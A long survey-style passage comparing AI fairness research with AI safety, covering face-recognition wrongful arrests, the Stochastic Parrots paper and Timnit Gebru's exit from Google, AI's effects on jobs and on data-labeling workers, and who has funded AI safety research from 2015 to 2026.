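False matches are the errors that lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

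In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the program that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, at a lower setting the program wrongly offered a match for 0.04 percent of white subjects, 4 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. The program's maker told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the problem (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

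Better software might not have solved the problem. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces knew the system was biased but lobbied to keep it because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Ben Green, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, tells Hendrix (2026) that fairness metrics matter less than what a system does once people use it, and the police case supports his view.

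### How the two framings differ

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, compare the fields by what each fears, which is extinction for AI safety and inequality for fairness research. The contrast is sharpest between fairness research and the part of AI safety concerned with catastrophe:

| | Fairness research | AI safety in the catastrophic sense |
|---|---|---|
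| Harm | Wrongful arrest, a lost job, a refused loan | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Victim | Groups that already face discrimination | Everyone, including people not yet born |
| Cause | Biased data, and institutions that act on the results | A capable machine with the wrong goal |
| Remedy | Outside audits, disclosure, appeals, sometimes a ban | Alignment research and limits on dangerous models |

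Researchers in both fields share Russell's complaint that a system built to improve one number neglects whatever that number doesn't measure. Gender Shades found that a program with respectable overall accuracy failed on a third of darker-skinned women.

Alignment researchers usually try to give the machine a better objective. Fairness researchers began that way too, but Andrus and colleagues note that they have become more willing to discuss cases in which nobody should build the system, such as police use of face recognition. Fairness researchers also pay more attention than alignment researchers to the history of the institutions involved. Alignment researchers can reply that history offers little guidance about a machine unlike any before it.

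### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the large language models that Google and OpenAI were building.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raised four main concerns about large language models. Training them uses a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are the least likely to benefit. Text from the internet overrepresents young men in rich countries, and lists of banned words, meant to remove pornography, also remove the writing of gay and transgender people. The datasets are too large for anyone to document. Finally, readers take fluent text to mean something, although the model only combines words according to how often they occur together, as a parrot might. The paper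 recommended that developers first weigh the environmental harm and expense, and spend more on choosing and documenting data.

The comparison with a parrot has become hard to reconcile with what language models can do, but the objections about data, documentation and cost don't depend on that comparison.

In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. By her account, the company had already approved the paper, and nobody would tell her who had objected. She replied that she would remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how. Otherwise, she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal group for women that the company's diversity work was pointless. On 2 December Google ended her employment immediately, citing that message. Gebru said Google had fired her.

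Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation. He wrote that the paper had reached reviewers a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly. About 2,700 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive apologized that her departure had led some to question their place at the company. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

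Dean had a point about the energy figures. The paper repeated another group's estimate that one especially elaborate training experiment had emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide. In 2021 Dean and several colleagues calculated that the true figure was about 3 tons. But a journal would normally ask for a correction of such an error, and Google had asked for a withdrawal. Gebru had offered to negotiate a date for leaving and Google chose one without her, so "resigned" is a poor description of what happened.

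The affair persuaded many fairness researchers that companies would not pay for criticism of their own products. In December 2021 Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

### The answer to the pause letter and the TESCREAL paper

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their coauthor Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic text and images, but objected to its focus on "powerful digital minds", which they considered imaginary. They attributed the harms to companies that exploited workers, took other people's data, filled the internet with synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make companies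 disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

Geoffrey Hinton stated the opposing view that May, just after leaving Google. When CNN asked why he had not supported Gebru, he said that her group's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. His argument, like Tegmark's, has no force for someone who thinks a takeover is nearly impossible.

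Gebru and Torres's 2024 TESCREAL paper traces transhumanism and related movements to eugenics. It also makes an engineering argument that has attracted less attention. To test a system, engineers need to know what it is for and where it will operate. A machine meant to do everything has no such description, so no test could justify calling an AGI safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks.

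This argument doesn't depend on the genealogy, and it resembles the view in system safety that a system is safe or unsafe only for a particular use. It also puts Gebru and Torres close to Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose building superintelligence for other reasons. Companies can answer that they test general models on many specific tasks, but those tests don't cover everything people will do with a model.

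Critics call the genealogy guilt by association, because a belief can be true regardless of who first held it. Gebru and Torres could reply that a belief's origins matter when people hold it without examining it, and that they want to explain why so many researchers treat AGI as an obvious goal. The emails among OpenAI's founders only partly fit this explanation, because rivalry with Google was at least as strong a motive.

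The other common reply is that society can deal with both kinds of harm. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in 2023 that people who worry about one need not dismiss the other, and logically they are right. Fairness researchers answer that legislators and funders have limited time and money, so in practice one concern may crowd out the other.

### Attempts to join the fields

In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticized dividing researchers into near-term and long-term camps. They argued that the labels conflate several separate questions, including how advanced the system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. For example, someone who studies present-day surveillance may be worried about its effects on democracy in 50 years. That person fits neither camp, though their work could be useful to both.

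Andrus and colleagues proposed starting with graduate students. Besides taking ethics classes, students would work on real public problems, much as law students do in legal clinics, and would learn where their own methods fail. An alignment student might discover at a bail hearing that the people involved disagree about the objective, and that learning from their behavior cannot settle the disagreement.

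Cooperation is hard partly because researchers in the two fields disagree about what a test of a model can show. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, criticizes benchmarks that treat a model as an isolated predictor, and wants to evaluate it together with the people and institutions around it. Researchers can learn a lot about whether a model would copy itself to another computer by testing the model alone, but not much about whether its use will put the wrong person in jail.

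### Bias under the heading of safety

The fields have met more often inside companies, where safety teams took over the subject of bias. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to its image generator in "Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2". If a user asked for a picture of a firefighter without specifying race or sex, the system would now produce a more varied set of people. The announcement concerns what the pictures look like and leaves out the artists whose work trained the system. OpenAI also gave people whom the pictures misrepresented no way to complain to anyone else.

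The document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 shows more clearly how AI safety absorbed fairness research. Its list of "safety challenges" includes "harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service", a classification that fairness researchers had developed. OpenAI responded to these harms by training the model further, having it refuse some requests, and adopting a usage policy that barred customers from using it for decisions in areas such as criminal justice and asylum. OpenAI took up the vocabulary of fairness research but not its demand for outside audits and appeals.

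The British discussion paper for the 2023 summit also listed bias, but it was meant to inform debate and didn't require anyone to test for it. The American prison law, by contrast, makes racial neutrality a separate requirement. It names the tool and the agency responsible, and requires the results to be published every year, even when they are embarrassing. The law hasn't removed the bias, but prisoners' lawyers can cite the figures.

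Some of the change has a practical reason, apart from the companies' interests. ProPublica could compare COMPAS's predictions with later arrests. A chatbot answers questions on every subject, and usually no later event shows whether an answer treated someone unfairly, so developers measure bias in the text itself. They can also do this before release, while ProPublica could examine COMPAS only after courts had used it on thousands of people. But if an employer uses the chatbot to reject job applicants, the rejections can still fall mainly on one group even if the text passes every test. Detecting this requires the employer's records, which the developer usually doesn't have.

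## Labor as an AI risk since 2013

In September 2013 two Oxford researchers estimated that 47 percent of jobs in the United States were at high risk of automation. Their estimate revived the worry about unemployment that Wiener had raised in 1949 and that American politicians had dropped in the late 1960s. People discussing AI and labor since then have often confused the question of whether AI will leave people without work with the question of what happens to the people whose work goes into AI, such as those who read abusive text so that a chatbot can learn to avoid it. The two problems need different remedies, such as retraining for graduates who can't find work and counseling for workers traumatized by what they read.

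### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from a government database that describes the skills each occupation needs. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations that they felt sure about. They marked an occupation 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then described 702 occupations by nine measures of what machines found difficult, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. From the 70 marked examples, a statistical model learned how these measures went with the marks. It gave every occupation a score f, which converts into a probability:

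probability that computers can do the job = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if this probability was above 0.7. Such occupations accounted for 47 percent of the 138 million jobs in the study, or about 65 million.

To check the model, they trained it on half of the marked occupations and had it predict the marks of the rest. It scored 0.89 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This shows that the researchers judged consistently, but not that they were right about what computers could do, since the model would have learned any mistakes in their marks.

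Frey and Osborne's estimate covers jobs that computers might be able to do in "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to predict how many new jobs would appear, so the estimate is not a forecast of unemployment, though it is easy to misread as one.

In Oxford, at least, the researchers who worried about superintelligence were also discussing job loss. Frey and Osborne thanked Nick Bostrom and several of his colleagues for suggestions on *The future of employment*, and the Future of Humanity Institute put the paper on its website.

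Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that machines replace tasks, not whole occupations. They took into account that people with the same job title do different things. One clerk may enter figures all day while another spends half the day with customers. They estimated that 9 percent of jobs in 21 mostly rich countries were automatable, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. A later task-based study of 32 countries, summarized by the Center for Jobs, found 14 percent of jobs highly vulnerable and another 32 percent somewhat less so.

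The lower figures don't mean that the remaining jobs are secure. If software takes over half the tasks of ten clerks, none of the ten jobs is automatable, but the employer may need only five clerks. But if the service becomes cheaper and attracts more customers, the employer may still need all ten. Neither method can distinguish between these outcomes.

### What the employment data show

Thirteen years later, the United States does not have mass unemployment. The unemployment rate fell to 4.03 percent in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs considers the layoffs merely delayed and expects another year of little hiring or firing. The low unemployment rate contradicts the popular reading of the 47 percent estimate, but not the estimate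 itself, which concerned what computers could do and set no firm date.

Frey and Osborne were less accurate about which jobs would be automated first. They expected computers to replace most workers in transport, offices and factories, and thought scientists and engineers would be safe because their work is creative. By 2025 the main concern was entry-level workers in software engineering and customer service. In May of that year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

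The best-known evidence for an effect on beginners is payroll data from the company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. The gap is 19 percent in the paper's August 2026 revision. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

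The gap persists when the economists exclude technology firms and account for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI. The economists therefore call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Official figures omit people who want a job but aren't searching, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that included those graduates. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it had not risen significantly either.

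A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), separates graduates by subject. For those whose subjects were most exposed to AI, employment was initially down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with Fairlie and Wu's result, because a programmer who takes a job in a shop loses income and a start in her profession but isn't unemployed. A fall that affects only some subjects can also disappear in an average for all graduates.

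The evidence on pay is harder to reconcile. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that real wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations after 2023, especially among the lowest earners, but found no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employment adjusted while base pay hardly changed. Edlich and Slok compare whole occupations, which may hide a fall in employment among young workers, but this doesn't explain the disagreement about wages.

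In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published the largest estimate of missing jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added on that trend. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

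The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, rather than AI, may explain part of the gap. Their figures on job advertisements point more specifically to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly moved. But those industries may also have hired unusually many beginners during the boom.

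If the main effect is that employers don't hire, some of the obvious measures will miss it. California now tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims, using a dashboard called the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), but a graduate who has never had a job usually can't file a claim.

### The workers who labeled text for ChatGPT

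A language model trained on text from the internet also learns the abusive language in it. OpenAI wanted a second program to detect descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, both in training data and in ChatGPT's answers. The program had to learn from examples that people had labeled. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya do the labeling.

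About three dozen people read the passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors. Workers told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and that counseling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that it offered sessions with licensed therapists.

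OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to the detector, and called classifying harmful material a necessary step in reducing violent and sexual content. It said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. This describes the contract accurately, but OpenAI had chosen the material and agreed to the price.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over a related project that involved collecting sexual and violent images. The workers no longer had to read the passages that had distressed them, but some lost their jobs and others moved to lower-paid work.

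In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. That July, several of the ChatGPT workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate their treatment. In the largest Kenyan lawsuit, more than 180 Facebook moderators sued the platform's owner, Meta, and in September 2024 an appeal court ruled that the case could go ahead in Kenya. In the United States, contractors sued the labeling company Scale AI in January 2025, alleging psychological injury from disturbing prompts. Scale said it warned people about sensitive material and let them opt out.

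The detector could protect millions of users from text that a few dozen people had to read all day. This may reduce total harm, but the workers were the ones harmed, while the users and OpenAI benefited.

The system-safety definition that Fearnley and Habli describe counts severe psychological damage as harm, so the workers' trauma qualifies as a safety problem even on a narrow view of safety. A developer could reduce the trauma with shorter shifts, higher pay and a right to refuse the worst material. It could also have a model do the labeling, as OpenAI proposed for content moderation in August 2023, which would spare the workers from reading the text but also eliminate their jobs.

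### What unions bargained for

Hollywood's screenwriters, represented by the Writers Guild of America, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The union's contract covered about 11,500 writers. The agreement that ended the strike lets studios use AI, but they can't make writers use it and must tell writers if material they're given comes from AI.

Rewriting a script normally pays less than writing an original one, and the writer may have to share the credit. Under the agreement, a draft generated by AI doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio that hires a writer to improve one can't use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. The guild reserved the right to challenge the training of AI on its members' scripts, but didn't win a ban on it.

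In December 2023 the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 American unions, signed an agreement with Microsoft. The company promised to inform union leaders about developments in AI, listen to workers while designing products, and support joint proposals on training and other policy. Microsoft also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when workers covered by the agreement try to organize. The promise to listen is weak because Microsoft can hear an objection and proceed anyway. Neutrality may matter more, since it helps workers form a union that can negotiate a binding contract. Workers at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, ratified such a contract in 2025, and it includes protections concerning AI.

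Unions have had less success with legislation. In 2025 California's legislature passed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, calling its requirements too broad. In November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies to tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. This would improve the statistics on such layoffs but wouldn't give workers a say in them.

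A contract protects people who already have jobs, but the clearest losses so far are among people whom employers haven't hired. A proposal from Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would reach them. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to spend some of the revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments for the unemployed because workers can demand better pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful.

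### Labor in safety reports and company research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats effects on the labor market as a systemic risk, which comes from the wide use of AI in society and doesn't require a malfunction or an attacker. Bengio and his colleagues describe economists' disagreement about how many jobs AI will replace, and early signs of lower demand for young workers. The report gives job loss official standing as a danger of AI, but it is a survey of evidence, so employers and governments can accept its findings without having to act on them.

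AI companies mostly study labor under the heading of economic impact. Since February 2025 Anthropic has published data on the tasks people use its models for, and outside economists, including Edlich and Slok, have drawn on it. In September 2026 it described three levels of disruption to American jobs. The headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, says this could happen within four years. Anthropic can publish such a scenario and still release the model that might bring it about. OpenAI's 2025 policy for dangerous capabilities covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not unemployment.

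The companies also pay for adaptation. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Training may help many people, but it won't be easy. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey forecast, estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupations over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

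Retraining helps people adjust to a decision their employer has already made. The screenwriters negotiated over the decision itself, including who may require the use of AI and whether it can lower a writer's pay. Wiener had gone further in 1949 by offering to help Reuther's union own the machines, a change in ownership that neither job-loss forecasts nor training grants bring about.

### Whether labor belongs under safety

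One argument for keeping job loss out of AI safety is that automation can benefit some people, whereas an accident such as a radiation overdose benefits nobody. A machine that does a bookkeeper's work harms the bookkeeper but may lower prices and create other jobs. Whether the bookkeeper finds one of those jobs depends largely on wages, public spending and interest rates, and AI engineers have no special knowledge of these. Labor also has its own ministries, courts and unions, and workers could lose influence if governments handed the subject to a safety institute in which they had no vote.

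People who want to include it can answer that those institutions usually act after employers have adopted a machine, while safety researchers test models before release. A test of whether a model can complete a day's programming alone is relevant to both loss of control and employment. Gina Raimondo, who runs RAISE US, also told Boak that unemployment could reach a level that would "destabilize our country and our democracy". If she is right, a government that plans for catastrophes needs to plan for unemployment too, and can't rely only on its training programs.

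Both arguments for exclusion have force when applied to job loss, but they are much weaker for data workers. Data workers' injuries are direct, developers can foresee them, and some come from work that a company commissioned to make its product safe. A safety assessment should therefore cover these injuries, whether or not it covers unemployment. On job loss, safety institutes can help by giving unions and labor ministries early results on what new models can do, but they can't decide whether a bookkeeper gets a share of what her employer saves, which is a matter for bargaining and taxation.

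## Who paid for AI safety research and its rivals, 2015–2026

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research outside the AI companies, ranked job loss below misuse and accidents. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It used the methods of effective altruism to choose its causes. In its early essays and grant pages, it explained why it chose AI, listed the sums it paid and, in one case, predicted how the grant would turn out.

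### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

The staff's first investigation, from 2015, is now online as Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They considered at length the dangers of losing control of a very capable machine and of people using AI for war or social control, but listed unemployment among the issues they had not examined closely. Dario Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu and one of their two scientific advisers on AI, suggested that AI's effect on relations between nuclear powers might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

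The staff had paused this work when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which they attended. Oddly, they took its open letter as a reason for concern whatever the signers had thought. If the signers wanted research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to study the question were neglecting it. That neglect would support funding research, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real. On the staff's reasoning, finding out what the signers thought couldn't count against the cause.

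In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the funder. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He then applied effective altruism's tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He considered the subject important because the stakes were far higher than in any American policy issue the funder had studied. He considered it neglected because only a few small groups worked on it, and few of their members had experience in mainstream AI research. Tractability had long been his main doubt, but he changed his mind, partly because researchers had shown him technical problems they could start on, and partly because he thought a funder could help a field grow even if its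 early research turned out to be useless.

This argument is about the next few decades, so it doesn't strictly depend on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. But longtermism strengthens it, because Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, and a small probability matters more if the loss includes every future generation.

He ranked job loss lower because it would probably come gradually, leaving time to respond, because it was less likely to be a global catastrophe, and because other people were already working on it. He added that this ranking could easily change. He also thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, and was willing to fund analysts who would make the case against regulation. For this funder at least, that is hard to reconcile with the charge that talk of catastrophe was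 a scheme to obtain regulation.

Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. To test his views, the staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, and 25 did. The staff met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly skeptical declined, so the conversations were a weak test of his worry.

### Early grants to OpenAI, MIRI and Berkeley

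Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million when OpenAI was still a young nonprofit, and in return got a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years. Karnofsky later said Open Philanthropy had wanted to help with governance at a crucial early time. The seat gave Open Philanthropy a vote in an organization that was building AI, which is a different kind of influence from paying for research.

The funder was much more hesitant about MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. It gave $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research. A year later it gave $3,750,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that this was largely because one outstanding machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Most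 of the funder's advisers remained unconvinced. The staff decided the research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable, and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Further general grants of $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020 brought the total to $14.6 million, more than twice what MIRI had taken in from all sources between 2010 and 2014.

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, aiming to give AI safety academic standing. One of Russell's collaborators was Bart Selman, who had co-led the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would make it easier for researchers to take up the subject. It predicted a 50 percent chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably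 good reputation. The grant came up for renewal in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the new sum as $11,955,246 over another five years.

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, gave money away faster than the first. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the fund in February, and by August it had promised or paid about $32 million for AI safety. This included $5 million for the research group Ought, $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on alignment theory, and $250,000 for AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. A funder already convinced of the danger therefore helped pay for one of the surveys that people cite to show how many researchers share its concern. The funding influenced which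 questions the researchers were asked, though it doesn't make their answers less sincere.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money, and some earlier grants may never have been paid in full, so even the $32 million figure could be too high. The collapse hurt projects that had hired people in expectation of promised grants, regardless of the quality of their research.

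### From $336 million in total to $1 billion a year

Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety since its founding, or 12 percent of its total giving, according to a count of its public grants updated in January 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to the field.

That monthly figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which also gives yearly totals for technical safety, security and training new people. These rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. But in March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because the staff had too little time to assess grants.

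Part of the change was that more of the funder's staff came to think that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and they loosened their procedures to match. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the person who investigated it. Twelve days after a first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, got $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. In 2025 the funder had spread slightly less than that over more than 200 grants for technical safety.

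Other estimates of Coefficient's giving in 2025 differ from its own. An outside count of public grants in two of its funds comes to about $400 million. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts the figure at nearly $490 million out of roughly $840 million, but that covers "long-term and existential risk", which includes other dangers such as pandemics. The highest of the three figures is 40 percent above the lowest.

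The field has other donors, including Jaan Tallinn, who had supported the Singularity Institute, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving. Rough estimates for the main funders add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. By these estimates, Coefficient's share falls from 72 to 56 percent.

A large part of the new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation gave nothing for AI safety in 2025. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion in grants over the next year (Almeida 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants for Health, AI Safety*). The grants are for disease research, economic opportunity, community programs and "AI resilience", which covers biological security, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. Perhaps a quarter of the money will go to AI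 safety. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it can fund more safety research when OpenAI's products sell well.

### Humanity AI and a rough comparison

Ten foundations with a background in civil rights, labor and the arts, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, formed Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation lists Humanity AI's five subjects as democracy, education, culture, labor and security. Each foundation makes its own grants in these areas, and a pooled fund was due to start making grants in 2026.

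The MacArthur Foundation's own first contribution was $10 million. It gave $2 million each to the AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics, $1 million each to New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, and $500,000 each to two smaller groups. Equitable Growth will study AI's effects on workers, and the Pulitzer Center supports journalists who investigate AI systems. Discrimination does not appear in any of the eight grant descriptions. AI Now, which began by studying bias and labor, received its grant for work on national security.

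| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own commitments, with a forecast for 2026 |
| Other safety funders | About $155 million | About $530 million | Outside estimates |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI safety only | $0 | About $250 million | Outside estimate of part of a pledge |
| Humanity AI | Just starting | About $100 million | Five-year pledge divided by five |

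If the figures are taken at face value, Coefficient alone will spend ten times as much as Humanity AI in 2026, and all the safety funders together will spend nearly 18 times as much, but these ratios are much less exact than they look.

A pledge is a promise to give, a commitment is a promise to a particular recipient, and a payment may come years later. The 2021 grant to the Berkeley center counts as $12 million in that year's commitments, although the center was to receive it over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. Humanity AI may spend little at first and much more later. Coefficient doesn't publish every grant, so outside counts miss some.

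The categories don't match either. Humanity AI's money also pays for education and the arts, so less than $100 million a year will go to fairness and labor. Its "security" heading includes driverless cars and automated loan decisions, which a safety engineer and a fairness researcher could each count as part of their own field. Coefficient's grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and is adding programs on the economics of AI.

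The table's omissions are a larger problem. Ford and MacArthur supported research on discrimination long before Humanity AI, often by giving civil rights groups general grants that don't mention AI. The table also excludes RAISE US's fund for training workers and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. For four companies in 2023, one estimate of this spending is $32 million, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is the number of safety researchers multiplied by twice their salary, to allow for computing and other costs. The companies have grown enormously since then. Their safety teams also work on bias, so it isn't clear which side of the comparison should include the money.

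Better data could change the ratio from ten to one to five or twenty to one, but only a very large omission would reverse the order. AI safety still receives far less than climate change, to which foundations and donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That would mean at least $450 million for AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's own $168 million and the modest size of the other funders that year. The estimate probably uses a broader definition.

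### How grants built a research community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four ways AI safety researchers come to share an outlook: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in her spare time. She then realizes that the community that influenced her decisions is also influencing what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

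Grants now support almost every step of such a career. A beginner can take a course from BlueDot Impact, a grantee that had trained more than 4,500 people by 2025, and look for work on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that came out of effective altruism. The next step may be MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It began as a side project of students linked to Stanford, with five fellows and a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Coefficient Giving reports that MATS now runs several groups a year, each of about 100 people, that it admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety. Some alumni work at AI companies and government institutes, so the funder's early support also affects organizations it doesn't fund.

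This community uses forecasts to help decide what is urgent. Berger cites Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as a sign that progress isn't slowing, and Coefficient is giving more, including to Epoch, partly because forecasts have shortened. The funder is therefore paying for some of the evidence it uses to decide how much to spend. This is less worrying because anyone can see that the models have improved. Berger also says he started out skeptical, and that colleagues who expected rapid progress made better predictions than he did.

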